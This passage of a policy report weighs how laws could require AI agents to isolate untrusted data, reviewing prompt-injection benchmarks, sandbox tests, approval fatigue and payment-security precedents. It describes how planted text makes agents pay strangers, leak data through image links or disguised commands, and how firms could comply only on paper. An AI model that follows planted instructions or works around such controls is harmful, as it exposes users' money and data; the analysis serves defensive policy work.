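| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
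| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | no data | no data | no data |

Neither control measurably reduced attacks. For nine of the ten results, the 95% confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true rate) overlapped the undefended agent's. In the tenth, the rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with Progent. Overlapping intervals do not prove that a control had no effect, but a drop as large as those in AgentDojo would have shown up. Progent also cut utility by 64–75% on three of the four models with utility data.

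Model-level defences did better in the same study. Meta SecAlign reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on a smaller Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one. On a set of tasks where attacks often worked, Nguyen and colleagues told the agent to follow only its user's instruction and repeated this after everything it read. Attack success fell from 58.2% to 14.3%, though one model also lost 16.9 points of utility. A developer could cite these results to argue that mandating isolation would make command-line agents worse and no safer.

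#### Why one tool is hard to divide

In AgentDojo, reading a message and paying a bill are separate tools, so ordinary code can allow one and block the other. On a command line, an agent uses the same tool to read a file and to send it to a stranger. A control has to determine a command's effect from its text, which is difficult because one command can start others and many different commands can produce the same result. A list of permitted commands strict enough to stop attacks also blocks much of the agent's legitimate work, which is consistent with Progent's loss of utility.

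Even a control that could determine what every command does might not be able to determine which ones to block. Many of the 20 attacks in this comparison contained instructions for the agent to change a project's configuration files. An agent that sets up software has to change such files, and whether a particular change is part of the task depends on what the user wanted.

The bug-fixing agents also used a command line, but isolation worked for them because their untrusted data arrived only in the bug report, and ordinary code could keep it away from the acting model. That model treated the files and the output of its own commands as safe. Nguyen and colleagues planted attacks in this kind of material, which an agent must read to do its job. To separate reading from acting there, a developer would have to put a second model between the agent and the result of nearly every command.

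#### Limits of the INFUSE comparison

The comparison disadvantaged isolation in several ways. None of the 20 attacks tried to steal data, although preventing data from reaching the wrong person is one of CaMeL's main strengths. A language model also scored each run from the agent's reasoning and commands, with instructions to count an agent as compromised if it followed planted text even partially. A run could therefore count as a successful attack even if the control blocked the agent's command, so the score may miss much of isolation's benefit. The scoring was also imprecise. In a sample that deliberately included many disputed runs, the judge missed 24 of the 60 that human reviewers considered compromised.

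The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is hard to interpret because a spending cap cut short its runs in the main test, so its low attack success rate without defenses may not reflect real resistance. The good results for Meta SecAlign and the reminders came from fixed attacks, but adapted attacks had beaten Meta SecAlign almost every time.

Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of the two systems. That is fair, and the full CaMeL might do better. But supporters of a mandate would need evidence that isolation works for these agents, not just reasons to doubt a negative result.

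More structured tools may help. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked against their command-line agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents with separate tools. The attack worked again in 22.4% of cases. Part of the drop may be chance, because they repeated only attacks that had already succeeded once. The commercial agents also differ from theirs in other ways.

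#### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks a forbidden change when a command tries to make it, so nobody has to interpret commands in advance. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested this with 117 commands that disguised a dangerous action, assuming an attacker already controlled the agent. With no control, 98.3% of the commands got through. Rules about the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, and a fuller set of checks reduced it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox reduced it to 7.7%.

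The full system also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks. The checks and the sandbox applied different rules about which folders the agent could change, a mismatch a developer could probably fix.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing tried commands against the real one, 66 gave a usable result, and 5 of those took effect. Only one clearly escaped the sandbox, by deleting a file on a different disk volume. Three others deleted files inside the agent's own working folder, where the sandbox allows changes. A sandbox would therefore do little to stop an attack that corrupts the project an agent is working on.

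Jing also told three recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, to require approval before anything dangerous, and they let through 89.8% to 100% of the disguised commands. These figures overstate how careless the models were, because Jing counted a request for approval as letting the command through, assuming that a hijacked agent would approve its own request. The study has a single author. It also starts with commands that an agent might propose, so it does not measure how often planted text would lead an agent to propose them.

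### Where isolation is cheap, costly or unproven

The case for isolation is strongest for agents with a narrow job and few kinds of input, such as arranging meetings or weighing product reviews. In tests of such agents, it stopped the attacks and barely reduced utility. Results should be similar for an invoice agent that can pay only saved suppliers, though none of these studies tested one.

For office assistants with separate tools, isolation stops most attacks, but its drawbacks vary with the model and with how much the user leaves unspecified. Ma and colleagues grouped AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left unspecified. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, a fixed attack succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 87.5% when the user told it to do whatever a document said. With Progent and two similar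 systems, the rate stayed at or below 11% in all three groups.

Part of that protection came from blocking the user's task along with the attack. When a user asks the agent only to follow a document, Progent often lets it do nothing except read, so the agent can't carry out the attacker's instruction or the document's legitimate ones. Only 4 of the study's 57 AgentDojo tasks were of this kind.

The loss of utility is clearer on AgentDyn, a newer test with more open-ended tasks. Progent left both models with less than 7% utility, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. CaMeL needs policies written for each group of tasks, and Ma and colleagues cite another team's finding that it completed none of the tasks. A newer system called ROPE, which blocks a sensitive action if a key detail came from untrusted content, kept most of the agent's utility and resisted rewritten attacks. Four of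 the researchers behind AutoDojo also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt offer office assistants a stronger guarantee. Their system allows an action only if everyone whose words influenced it has permission to take that action, which is close to the rule of thumb that David C recommends. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using Ben's report, both must have permission to change the record. This works well between colleagues, but a stranger who emails the company has no such permission, so after reading the stranger's message, the assistant could do very little on the employee's behalf.

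The guarantee also requires a complete and accurate record of whose words reached the model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about utility. Their AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so they have not yet shown the system blocking a harmful action in a realistic task.

Coding agents are the hardest case. Strict isolation works but has significant drawbacks when untrusted data arrives through one known channel, such as a bug report. Nobody has yet shown that isolation can stop attacks and keep the agent useful when any file or program output might contain planted text. For those agents, the evidence is better for a sandbox, which limits the damage without separating the model that reads from the model that acts.

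## Can a rule say what isolation is?

A law that treats an invoice agent and a coding agent differently needs a clause that an inspector can apply to both. Besides design rules and performance rules, legislators could write a capability rule, which limits the powers an agent may combine, or a process rule, which prescribes the steps a firm takes before selling an agent. These clauses are illustrations, and the 1% figure is arbitrary.

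| Kind of rule | Specimen clause |
|---|---|
| Design rule | The component of an AI agent that reads untrusted data may not call tools that take consequential actions. |
| Capability rule | Unless a person approves its actions, an AI agent may combine only two of these powers in one session: reading untrusted data, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating outside. |
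| Performance rule | No more than 1% of attacks on an AI agent may succeed in the regulator's test. |
| Process rule | Before selling an AI agent, the developer must assess in writing the risk from untrusted data and justify the design it chose. |

Four agents make useful test cases. An inbox summariser reads a user's email and displays summaries, but cannot send, move or delete anything. An invoice payer reads suppliers' emails and pays the amounts they request. A shopping assistant works in the user's browser, logged in to their accounts, and places orders. A coding agent works on a software project through a command line.

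### The design rule

The summariser complies with the clause because it has no consequential tool to call. But an image in a summary can send private data to an outsider's server, as in EchoLeak, and displaying an answer does not count as using a tool under the clause. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state a wider principle, under which untrusted input must be unable to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. The agent's output must also not create risks later, for example through embedded links. This principle would cover EchoLeak, but compliance would be much harder for a developer to prove, since a false summary might also "trigger" a payment by persuading the user to make one.

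An agent that pays invoices with a single model breaks the rule. Its developer can satisfy the rule's wording by adding a second model and passing it the account number, but planted text can still determine who gets paid, as in the dual-model design. A longer clause could forbid untrusted data from setting a payment's destination unless ordinary code checks that destination.

The developer might also let the reading model write a summary for the acting model. If a summary of untrusted data counts as untrusted data, the rule bans even the short hints in Twin Agent. If it does not, the summary can carry planted text to the acting model, and the rule achieves almost nothing. Legislators would have to specify what the models may pass to each other, perhaps only numbers and fixed choices.

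The shopping assistant works mostly by clicking. One click enlarges a photograph and another places an order, so the clause has to apply to each use of the clicking tool, not to the tool as a whole.

The rule goes too far for the coding agent. The agent reads files and runs commands through the same command line, so the clause would ban it in its usual form. A sandbox seems to be the better protection for such agents, but using one would not clearly satisfy the clause.

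### The Rule of Two

The capability rule comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of the three powers in a session, which lasts until the model restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three in one session should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

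An inspector could apply much of this by listing what an agent reads and which tools it has, without studying how its models fit together. That is a considerable advantage over the design rule.

The summariser has only the first two powers, so it passes. If legislators defined outside communication to include any request that an agent's answer causes a browser to send, Copilot at the time of EchoLeak would have had all three powers and failed, even before anyone found the particular gap.

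The invoice payer has all three powers. Its developer could require approval for each payment or restrict one of the powers. In Meta's email example, an agent that can write only to trusted recipients counts as lacking the third power, even though it still sends email. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent that can pay only saved suppliers would comply. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the clause's wording, because paying a saved supplier still changes something. A statute would have to define how far a developer must restrict a power before it stops counting.

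Meta's travel assistant resembles the shopping assistant. It asks the user to confirm every booking or payment, and it opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it wrote. A shop's customers would probably accept one confirmation per order.

Meta's Rule of Two is too lenient towards agents that have no private data. Meta describes a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms on any site without approval. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers harmful changes as well as data theft, whereas his own test covers only theft. But he added that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things is unsafe even without private data. Planted text could make the research assistant send abuse through a company's contact form. He also noted that an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple.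 Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

A coding agent usually has all three powers. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent gives up the first, handling untrusted data, by filtering everything it reads by author. This could suit a company's own code, but an agent that reads open-source packages would need approval for its actions.

A developer could also get around the rule by splitting the work across sessions. The agent could browse the web and save notes in one session, then open the notes in another with access to private files and email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that harmful influence can persist in an agent's memory across tasks. The clause should therefore treat notes from untrusted data as untrusted. Meta also lets an agent change its powers partway through a session,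 for example by browsing first, then cutting off communication before opening internal systems. That prevents theft, but text the agent has already read could still make it corrupt internal records unless the developer also blocks changes to them.

### Performance and process rules

A performance rule would allow a coding agent that resists attacks without isolation, but the rule's usefulness would depend on the test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted attacks beat most of the twelve defences, and Willison adds that 500 human contestants, competing for $20,000 in prizes, defeated all of them. If a regulator published a fixed set of attacks, the test would soon measure how well developers had prepared for those attacks, while hiring live attackers would make the results depend partly on the attackers' skill and budget.

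Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results that a regulator would find hard to interpret. Auto mode replaces most requests for approval with an automated check on each action. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 attacks ten times each on coding agents that also controlled a browser. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check. Only Claude Code would have met the 1% limit. However, the attackers had tuned their messages to an older Claude model that was not in the test, and attackers who could study the current product might do better.

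One limit cannot suit all four agents either. If 1% of attacks succeed, a summariser may mislead a few users, but an invoice payer will lose companies money. The regulator also has to define a successful attack. A test that counts only harmful actions would pass every summariser, however badly planted text distorted its answers.

All four developers can satisfy the process rule by writing a document. The summariser's developer may need only a page, and the coding agent's developer can explain why a sandbox suits the agent better than separation. But the invoice payer's developer can write that training and a filter are adequate, and the rule gives an inspector little basis for disagreeing.

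A process rule would work better if it prescribed the questions a developer must answer. OpenAI suggests asking which low-trust inputs can influence an agent's plan, and what the worst effect is that the agent can complete before an independent decision intervenes. For an unprotected agent that pays invoices, a truthful developer would have to answer that a stranger's email can cause it to empty the account. A developer who had signed that statement would struggle to defend against a later negligence claim.

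| Rule | Where it demands too much | Where it demands too little | How a firm could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Coding agents | Leaks through displayed answers | Pass the stranger's account number between two models |
| Capability | Coding agents that read outside code | Agents without private data that can still do harm | Split one task into sessions, or add approvals nobody reads |
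| Performance | Low-risk agents, if the limit is strict | Invoice payers, if the limit is lenient | Prepare for a known test |
| Process | Small developers of harmless agents | Any agent whose developer argues well | Write a standard document |

### Whether a colleague's email is untrusted

Three of the four clauses use the term "untrusted data", so it matters whether the term covers messages from the user's colleagues, which an office assistant will constantly read. Legislators might treat every message from inside the company as trusted. That rule would be easy to apply, but a colleague may forward a stranger's message, or an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account.

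The colleague may also have an agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an agent cannot safely send email within an organisation without review, because planted text could make the agent ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action. The coworker's agent would then receive the attacker's request from a genuine internal address. Meta's suggestion that an agent might accept email only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, has the same weakness, since a hijacked agent could send phishing messages to its user's friends, an attack that Meta itself lists.

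Treating all email as untrusted would avoid these mistakes, but an assistant could then do almost nothing in response to a message from the user's manager. David C recommends a less restrictive rule of thumb, under which an agent reading a colleague's email would keep only the privileges that colleague has. It could book a meeting room at the colleague's request, but it could open the payroll only if the colleague works in payroll. According to The Record, the person who proposed the idea admitted that it would still "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

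A workable definition would classify text as trusted or untrusted by who wrote it rather than who sent it. A stranger's text would stay untrusted after a colleague forwarded it, as would anything a colleague's agent wrote after reading it. The developer would need reliable records of authorship, and the agent would have to treat text without them as untrusted. An attacker who hijacked a trusted account could still get around this definition, as they could get around most office security.

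### Whether habitual approval counts as isolation

Meta accepts human approval as a way to supervise an agent with all three powers, though it warns that users may confirm requests blindly. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

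The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing approvals with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But other evidence also suggests that user approval is unreliable. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent had run with automatic approval. Users can also approve a short command such as `python3 setup.py` that doesn't show what the script will do.

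People judge an agent's request better when it shows what will happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

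The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional request, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. With a new screen that repeated the user's original limit and explained what the file contained, they approved 24.2%. With a full list of events in time order, they approved 32.5%, but the study was too small to show that the new screen was better than the list. Volunteers took about twice as long with the new screen as with the conventional request, and they approved slightly fewer of the legitimate actions.

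Approval is therefore closer to a filter than to isolation. Code outside the model can force the agent to ask for approval, but the attack stops only if the reviewer notices it. A law could still accept approval for rare, clear decisions, such as an invoice-paying agent's first payment to a new account. It should not accept approval for a coding agent that makes hundreds of requests a day. For cases in between, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes evidence that people are actually reviewing requests: how long they take, how often they change or reject a request, and whether they catch bad requests planted as a test. The system blocks the planted requests before they take effect. A rule that required a minimum score on planted requests would be a performance rule for the human reviewer.

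Developers can also have agents ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission requests by 84%. Users may give the remaining requests more attention, but the protection depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly. Anthropic's engineers describe that as high-maintenance work, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

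### Which actions are consequential

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define consequential actions as those with negative side effects on the system or its environment. This expresses the aim well, but nobody can apply it before knowing how an action will turn out. OpenAI comes closer to a list, naming changes to live systems, movement of sensitive data, and material external or financial actions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) told NIST that human oversight should focus on actions such as financial transfers and system changes, not routine tasks such as retrieving information.

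But retrieval can be harmful. EchoLeak showed that a web address can carry a secret, so the law would have to class fetching as consequential when the agent composes the address itself. A message can also commit its sender. In Yao's Davos example, the agent paid nothing when it accepted the sponsorship, but its user eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Under this scheme, the shopping assistant could freely add goods to a basket but not pay for them. Categories that are too broad make the agent stop for harmless actions, and very fine ones take constant work to maintain.

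Coding agents expose a weakness in the test of reversibility. A programmer can usually undo an edit to a file, but only until someone relies on it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could add a reference to a malicious package and wait for the programmer to install it.

Even a good list of actions misses harms that depend on combinations or context. In the auditor example, every action was permitted, and the harm came from what the agent had put in the file. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. A statute could reasonably list payments, new contracts, transfers of private data, permanent deletion, changes to access rights and running code outside a sandbox, and let a regulator extend the list. The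 list would have gaps, but a developer could at least check a product against it.

### Technology neutrality and its price

CCIA objects to any law this detailed. It wants government to define the required safety outcomes and let firms decide how to build agents, and it compares this to aviation's move towards performance-based rules. The EU made a similar choice in the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act regulates AI systems, not architectural patterns, and that legislators chose a functional definition so they would not have to keep revising it.

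CCIA's concern about freezing today's designs is legitimate, although the group represents technology firms. A design rule is based on the assumption that models cannot reliably separate commands from data. If a future model could, developers would still have to pay for two models and lose part of the agent's usefulness for no benefit. Agents also change during use. According to Cybersecurity Dive, BSA, another industry group, told NIST that "static policy enforcement" is difficult because agents switch between tools. A detailed rule might hurt small firms most. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that every firm has the resources of the largest ones.

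However, a performance rule needs a way to measure outcomes, and CCIA's own filing describes current methods for evaluating agents as "in their infancy". Without a trusted test, such a rule tends to become a duty to be reasonably secure.

Such a duty leaves firms unsure what they must do. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so developers had to interpret the AI Act for themselves. A large company can pay lawyers to write a convincing justification and defend it for years. A firm with five engineers may overspend on protection or ignore the duty. A precise rule is much easier to understand, though it costs more to implement in some products. Industry wants some of that precision too. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents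 to NIST's questions on agent security saw a role for government in offering implementation guidance and promoting standards.

The two sides also agree on more than their public positions suggest. In the Technology Policy Institute's account of more than 80 responses, Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argue for at least one layer of deterministic enforcement outside the model. Elastic and CrowdStrike have a commercial interest in this because they sell security products, but Perplexity sells AI products that such a layer would constrain. A law could require that layer without mentioning dual models, tags or sandboxes. It would still be a design rule, but it should go out of date more slowly than one that names specific techniques.

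### A presumption in favour of isolation

Legislators could set a definite requirement and still leave room for better designs by presuming that isolation is necessary. A clause might read: "If an AI agent reads untrusted data and can take a listed action, code outside the model must limit what that data can cause, unless the developer shows that another design is at least as safe."

The summariser would fall outside the clause once its developer stopped it from loading outside addresses. The invoice payer would comply by paying only saved suppliers. For the shopping assistant, code could fix the delivery address and cap the price, and the user could approve the final order. A dishonest seller could still steer the assistant to a poor product within the price cap, much as a hotel description tells a booking agent to choose the expensive suite in an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.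 A coding agent's sandbox would count if it blocks a listed action, such as sending private data to an unknown server.

A developer that preferred an automated check like Anthropic's could try to prove that it was as safe as the default. The burden of proof would then fall on the firm that knows the product best and has the most reason to pay for testing. Large firms would still have an advantage in seeking exceptions, but small developers would know at least one design that complied and could follow it without commissioning studies.

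Whether a developer can obtain an exception depends on what "at least as safe" is measured against. If the comparison is a design that no wording can defeat, a model that resists 99.9% of attacks is still less safe, so nobody can obtain an exception. If it is a typical isolated product, including its mistakes, almost any firm with a good filter and a sympathetic expert may obtain one. A better test would give the same attackers the same time and money against both designs, and compare the harm they caused instead of the number of attacks that worked. A filter that occasionally let through a misleading summary might then qualify, but one that occasionally let a stranger empty a bank account would not. If the results were too uncertain to decide, the developer would have to isolate the agent.

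## What earlier security mandates and liability shifts achieved

A presumption in favour of isolation would achieve little if firms ignored it or complied only on paper. Four earlier attempts by card companies and governments to change security design are recent enough to compare: a liability rule for American payment cards, a European rule on how customers confirm payments, a UK law on device passwords, and a similar law in California.

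### Chip cards in American shops

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time a shop reads it, so a thief can copy the data onto a blank card. A chip generates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code can't be reused. Startup Beat notes that some European countries had used chip cards since the 1990s. American shops had little reason to pay for new terminals, because when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that had issued the real card usually bore the loss.

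The card networks changed this by contract, without any new law. According to Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*, from 1 October 2015 the bank or merchant that had not adopted chip technology bore the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could read only stripes, the shop generally paid. Visa had started the move to chips in 2011, so banks and merchants had about four years to prepare.

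Most shops still missed the date. In September 2015, chip cards worked at 392,000 merchant locations, fewer than one in ten. Visa counted 766,000 by that December. Two years later the number was 2.7 million, according to ATM Marketplace's *Visa charts 70 percent drop in card present fraud post-EMV* (2018). PYMNTS reports that it reached about 3.5 million, or roughly 75% of storefronts, by March 2019. Monthly spending in chip transactions rose from $4.8 billion in September 2015 to $84 billion in June 2019, according to Visa (2019).

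Counterfeit fraud fell by 80 percent at merchants that had upgraded to chip terminals, according to Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019). The fall across all merchants, which Visa measures separately, was probably smaller, because a counterfeiter could take the same card to a shop that still read magnetic stripes. The liability rule may not be the only cause of the fall, because thieves had stolen the card data of millions of customers of the retailer Target in 2013, which gave banks and shops another reason to upgrade.

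Chips also don't protect online purchases, where the buyer only types in the card's number, so part of the 80% reduction came from fraudsters moving online.

The rule was hard on some merchants that were trying to comply. Many had bought chip readers but could not switch them on until they passed a certification that banks required, and they had to cover losses from counterfeit cards while they waited. Some sued. In July 2016 Visa temporarily stopped banks from charging merchants for such losses under $25.

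Even so, the rule avoided most of the difficulties of a negligence case. Nobody had to show that a merchant had been careless, and no expert had to explain the payment system to a jury. The network had a record of each disputed purchase and the terminal used, and its contracts bound both sides.

### Two proofs of identity for European payments

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The customer must supply two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). This design rule took effect across the EU in stages that ended in 2020.

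Card payments made with strong authentication have less fraud. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) cites Cypriot central bank figures showing that, in the first half of 2025, fraud took €11 of every €100,000 spent by card with strong authentication and €37 of every €100,000 spent without it. For the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), reported jointly with the European Central Bank that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law does not require strong authentication.

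Neither comparison isolates the effect of the rule, because the payments differ in other ways. The Cypriot central bank partly blamed the high fraud on cross-border payments on poor cooperation between payment firms in different countries. Many of those payments also lack strong authentication, so the comparison would exaggerate the rule's benefit. But small contactless purchases, which are low-risk, made up 79% of card payments without strong authentication in 2024, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. Including them would hide some of the benefit.

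Credit transfers with strong authentication sometimes have more fraud than those without it. Payment Expert (2025) reports that regulators attribute this to banks applying strong authentication more consistently to riskier transfers.

The extra step can lose sales, because a customer whose code arrives late or whose phone has no signal may give up on the purchase. Fraud statistics leave out these lost sales, so nobody can tell from them whether the rule saved more money than it cost. Regulators limited the losses by exempting some payments, but the EBA reports that fraudsters often target those payments.

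One exemption closely resembles a presumption in favour of isolation. A payment firm may skip strong authentication for a low-risk online card payment if it keeps its fraud rate below a limit. The limit is 0.13% for payments up to €100 and tightens to 0.01% for payments up to €500. The firm must therefore follow the prescribed design unless its results show that it can control fraud without it. This works because payment firms record the euro value of nearly every fraud that customers report, but the developer of an AI office assistant has no comparable record of leaks.

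### Default passwords in the UK

In 2016 a program called Mirai hijacked hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying a short list of passwords that manufacturers had set on every unit of a product. A British law that took effect on 29 April 2024 bans such passwords on consumer devices. Each password must be unique to the device or chosen by the user, and manufacturers can't set guessable ones, such as passwords that count upwards from one unit to the next. The law also requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting security flaws and to state how long they will supply updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 a day.

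Many manufacturers were not ready shortly before the deadline. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), surveyed 33 manufacturers and found that 52% had already met the password rule for all their products. The researchers also checked public information on 70 companies and judged that 46% complied at least partly. Manufacturers generally found the password rule straightforward but had more trouble with the duty to state an update period, which only 27% had met. The survey sample is weak because the researchers had identified 394 manufacturers and some refused to take part for fear of revealing non-compliance.

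Later evidence is encouraging but doesn't show that the British law was responsible. *Am I Just Dumb?* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán et al., 2026) examined six bestselling devices bought in the Netherlands and found no password shared between units. The printer had a unique PIN on a label, and the camera's local account was off until the owner created one. The British law does not apply in the Netherlands, although manufacturers often sell the same device in both countries. Shared passwords may also have been uncommon before the law. The paper cites a 2019 study in which only 4.7% of 170 device manuals mentioned a default password, though a manual may omit one that exists.

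The law has so far worked with little visible punishment. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces it, along with many other product laws. In the year to March 2026, OPSS completed more than 100 assessments of connected products and described part of its work as "building evidence for future enforcement". It took 21 formal enforcement actions that year under all the laws it enforces. None of the actions it published for the year was under the device security law, and those actions concern construction products, toys and other physical hazards. The law firm CMS calls the regulator's approach "proportionate and pragmatic".

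A password law also takes years to have its full effect because people keep old devices. Australia brought in a similar ban on 4 March 2026. MinterEllison's *Cyber security standards for consumer smart devices* mentions the Masjesu botnet, which was still spreading through unchanged default passwords. An isolation rule could work much faster for agents that run on the developer's servers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for every customer without anyone replacing a device.

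### California's "reasonable security feature"

California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), in force since 1 January 2020, requires manufacturers to give every connected device a "reasonable security feature or features" suited to the device and the information it handles. If people can log in to the device from outside their local network, the law counts either of two features as reasonable: a password unique to each unit, or a requirement that the user set up a new means of logging in before first use.

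The general duty has not given manufacturers much guidance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) complained that nothing in state law explained what "reasonable" meant for a particular feature. Pivot Point Security, a consultancy, has spoken to several manufacturers that treat the law as only a password rule. It thinks they are wrong, and the law's text supports that view, because the password options are "subject to all of the requirements" of the general duty. A camera with a unique password and an unprotected video feed might well break the law.

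The effect of California's law is the hardest of the four to measure. Only government lawyers, such as the Attorney General, can enforce it, so a customer whose camera is hijacked cannot sue under it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the law also names no specific penalties. In the British survey, conducted about four years after California's rule began, barely half of the manufacturers met a similar password rule for all their products. This is only weak evidence that the Californian law had failed to change the market, because some of the manufacturers may not have sold in California and 18% said the password rule was not relevant to them.

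The manufacturers' reading of the law matters for agents. If a statute required "reasonable security" and added that an agent with two separate models would count as reasonable, many developers would build the two models, pass the stranger's account number between them and stop there. A legislator who wants to give an example should therefore choose one that protects people even if firms do nothing else, such as a check on where money and private files can go.

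### Why firms could comply with the chip and password rules

Chip cards and unique passwords were good subjects for a rule for similar reasons. An outsider could check compliance without studying the whole product, the technology already worked, and the rule fell on someone who could install it. *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020) similarly argues that California's password rule is fairly easy to implement, needs little upkeep and adequately defends against attacks that use default passwords.

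Agents vary in how far they share these features.

| Requirement | How someone could check it | Was the technology ready? | Who could make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards | See whether the card and the terminal use chips | Yes, after years of use in Europe | The bank for the card, the merchant for the terminal |
| Strong authentication | Try to pay without a second proof, allowing for exemptions | Yes | Banks, with changes by online shops |
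| Unique passwords | Compare several units of one product | Yes | The manufacturer |
| "Reasonable security" | Argue about the particular device | Depends on the feature | The manufacturer |
| An invoice agent that pays only saved suppliers | Send it an invoice with a new account number | Yes, though researchers have not tested this exact agent | The agent's developer |
| An office assistant that limits where files can go | Inspect every route out, including images and links | Partly | The agent's developer, unless the user adds tools |
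| A coding agent that separates reading from acting | Trace every file and command result | No | The developer, the user and the makers of added tools |

Like a chip terminal, the invoice agent is easy to test, because one email is enough to show whether it will pay a stranger. The office assistant is harder to test. EchoLeak sent data out through a Teams service on a list of approved sites, so an inspector who tested only the obvious routes would have passed Copilot. For coding agents, requiring full separation would have none of the advantages of the password rule, but requiring a sandbox would have some.

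The device market also shows why it matters which party the law targets. *Superspreaders* (2021) identified 31,950 infected devices from 70 manufacturers in 68 countries, and nine manufacturers accounted for almost half of them. A regulator that persuaded those nine to change their designs could do more than one that tried to educate millions of owners. Regulators could probably also reach most users of office assistants through a few large vendors, but not the users who assemble their own agents.

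In their main experiment, Van Harten and colleagues left the task to owners instead, giving 28 people official advice to change default passwords and watching each of them try it on three devices. In 84 attempts, only one person reached a password on the device itself. Fifty attempts ended at the password for the owner's online account, and in 49 of those the person wrongly believed they had followed the advice. Half the participants blamed themselves for the difficulty. Users told to check whether their agent keeps untrusted data away from its tools would have even less information to guide them.

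Waiting until a technology is fully mature before requiring it would be a mistake, though. Chip cards had worked in Europe for years while American shops mostly ignored them, and the number of American locations that accepted them nearly doubled in the three months after September 2015. Developers of invoice agents could be in a similar position now, with a workable protection but not enough reason to install it. The argument does not extend to coding agents, because they lack a workable protection. Pressure on American merchants would not have helped if chip cards had not worked.

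### Tricked customers

The comparison could still mislead, because chips, strong authentication and unique passwords all keep out impostors who have copied a card, stolen a card number or guessed a password. A hijacked agent uses its own account and permissions, and the attacker has changed only what it does with them. These precedents may therefore be very weak evidence of how much harm an isolation rule would prevent.

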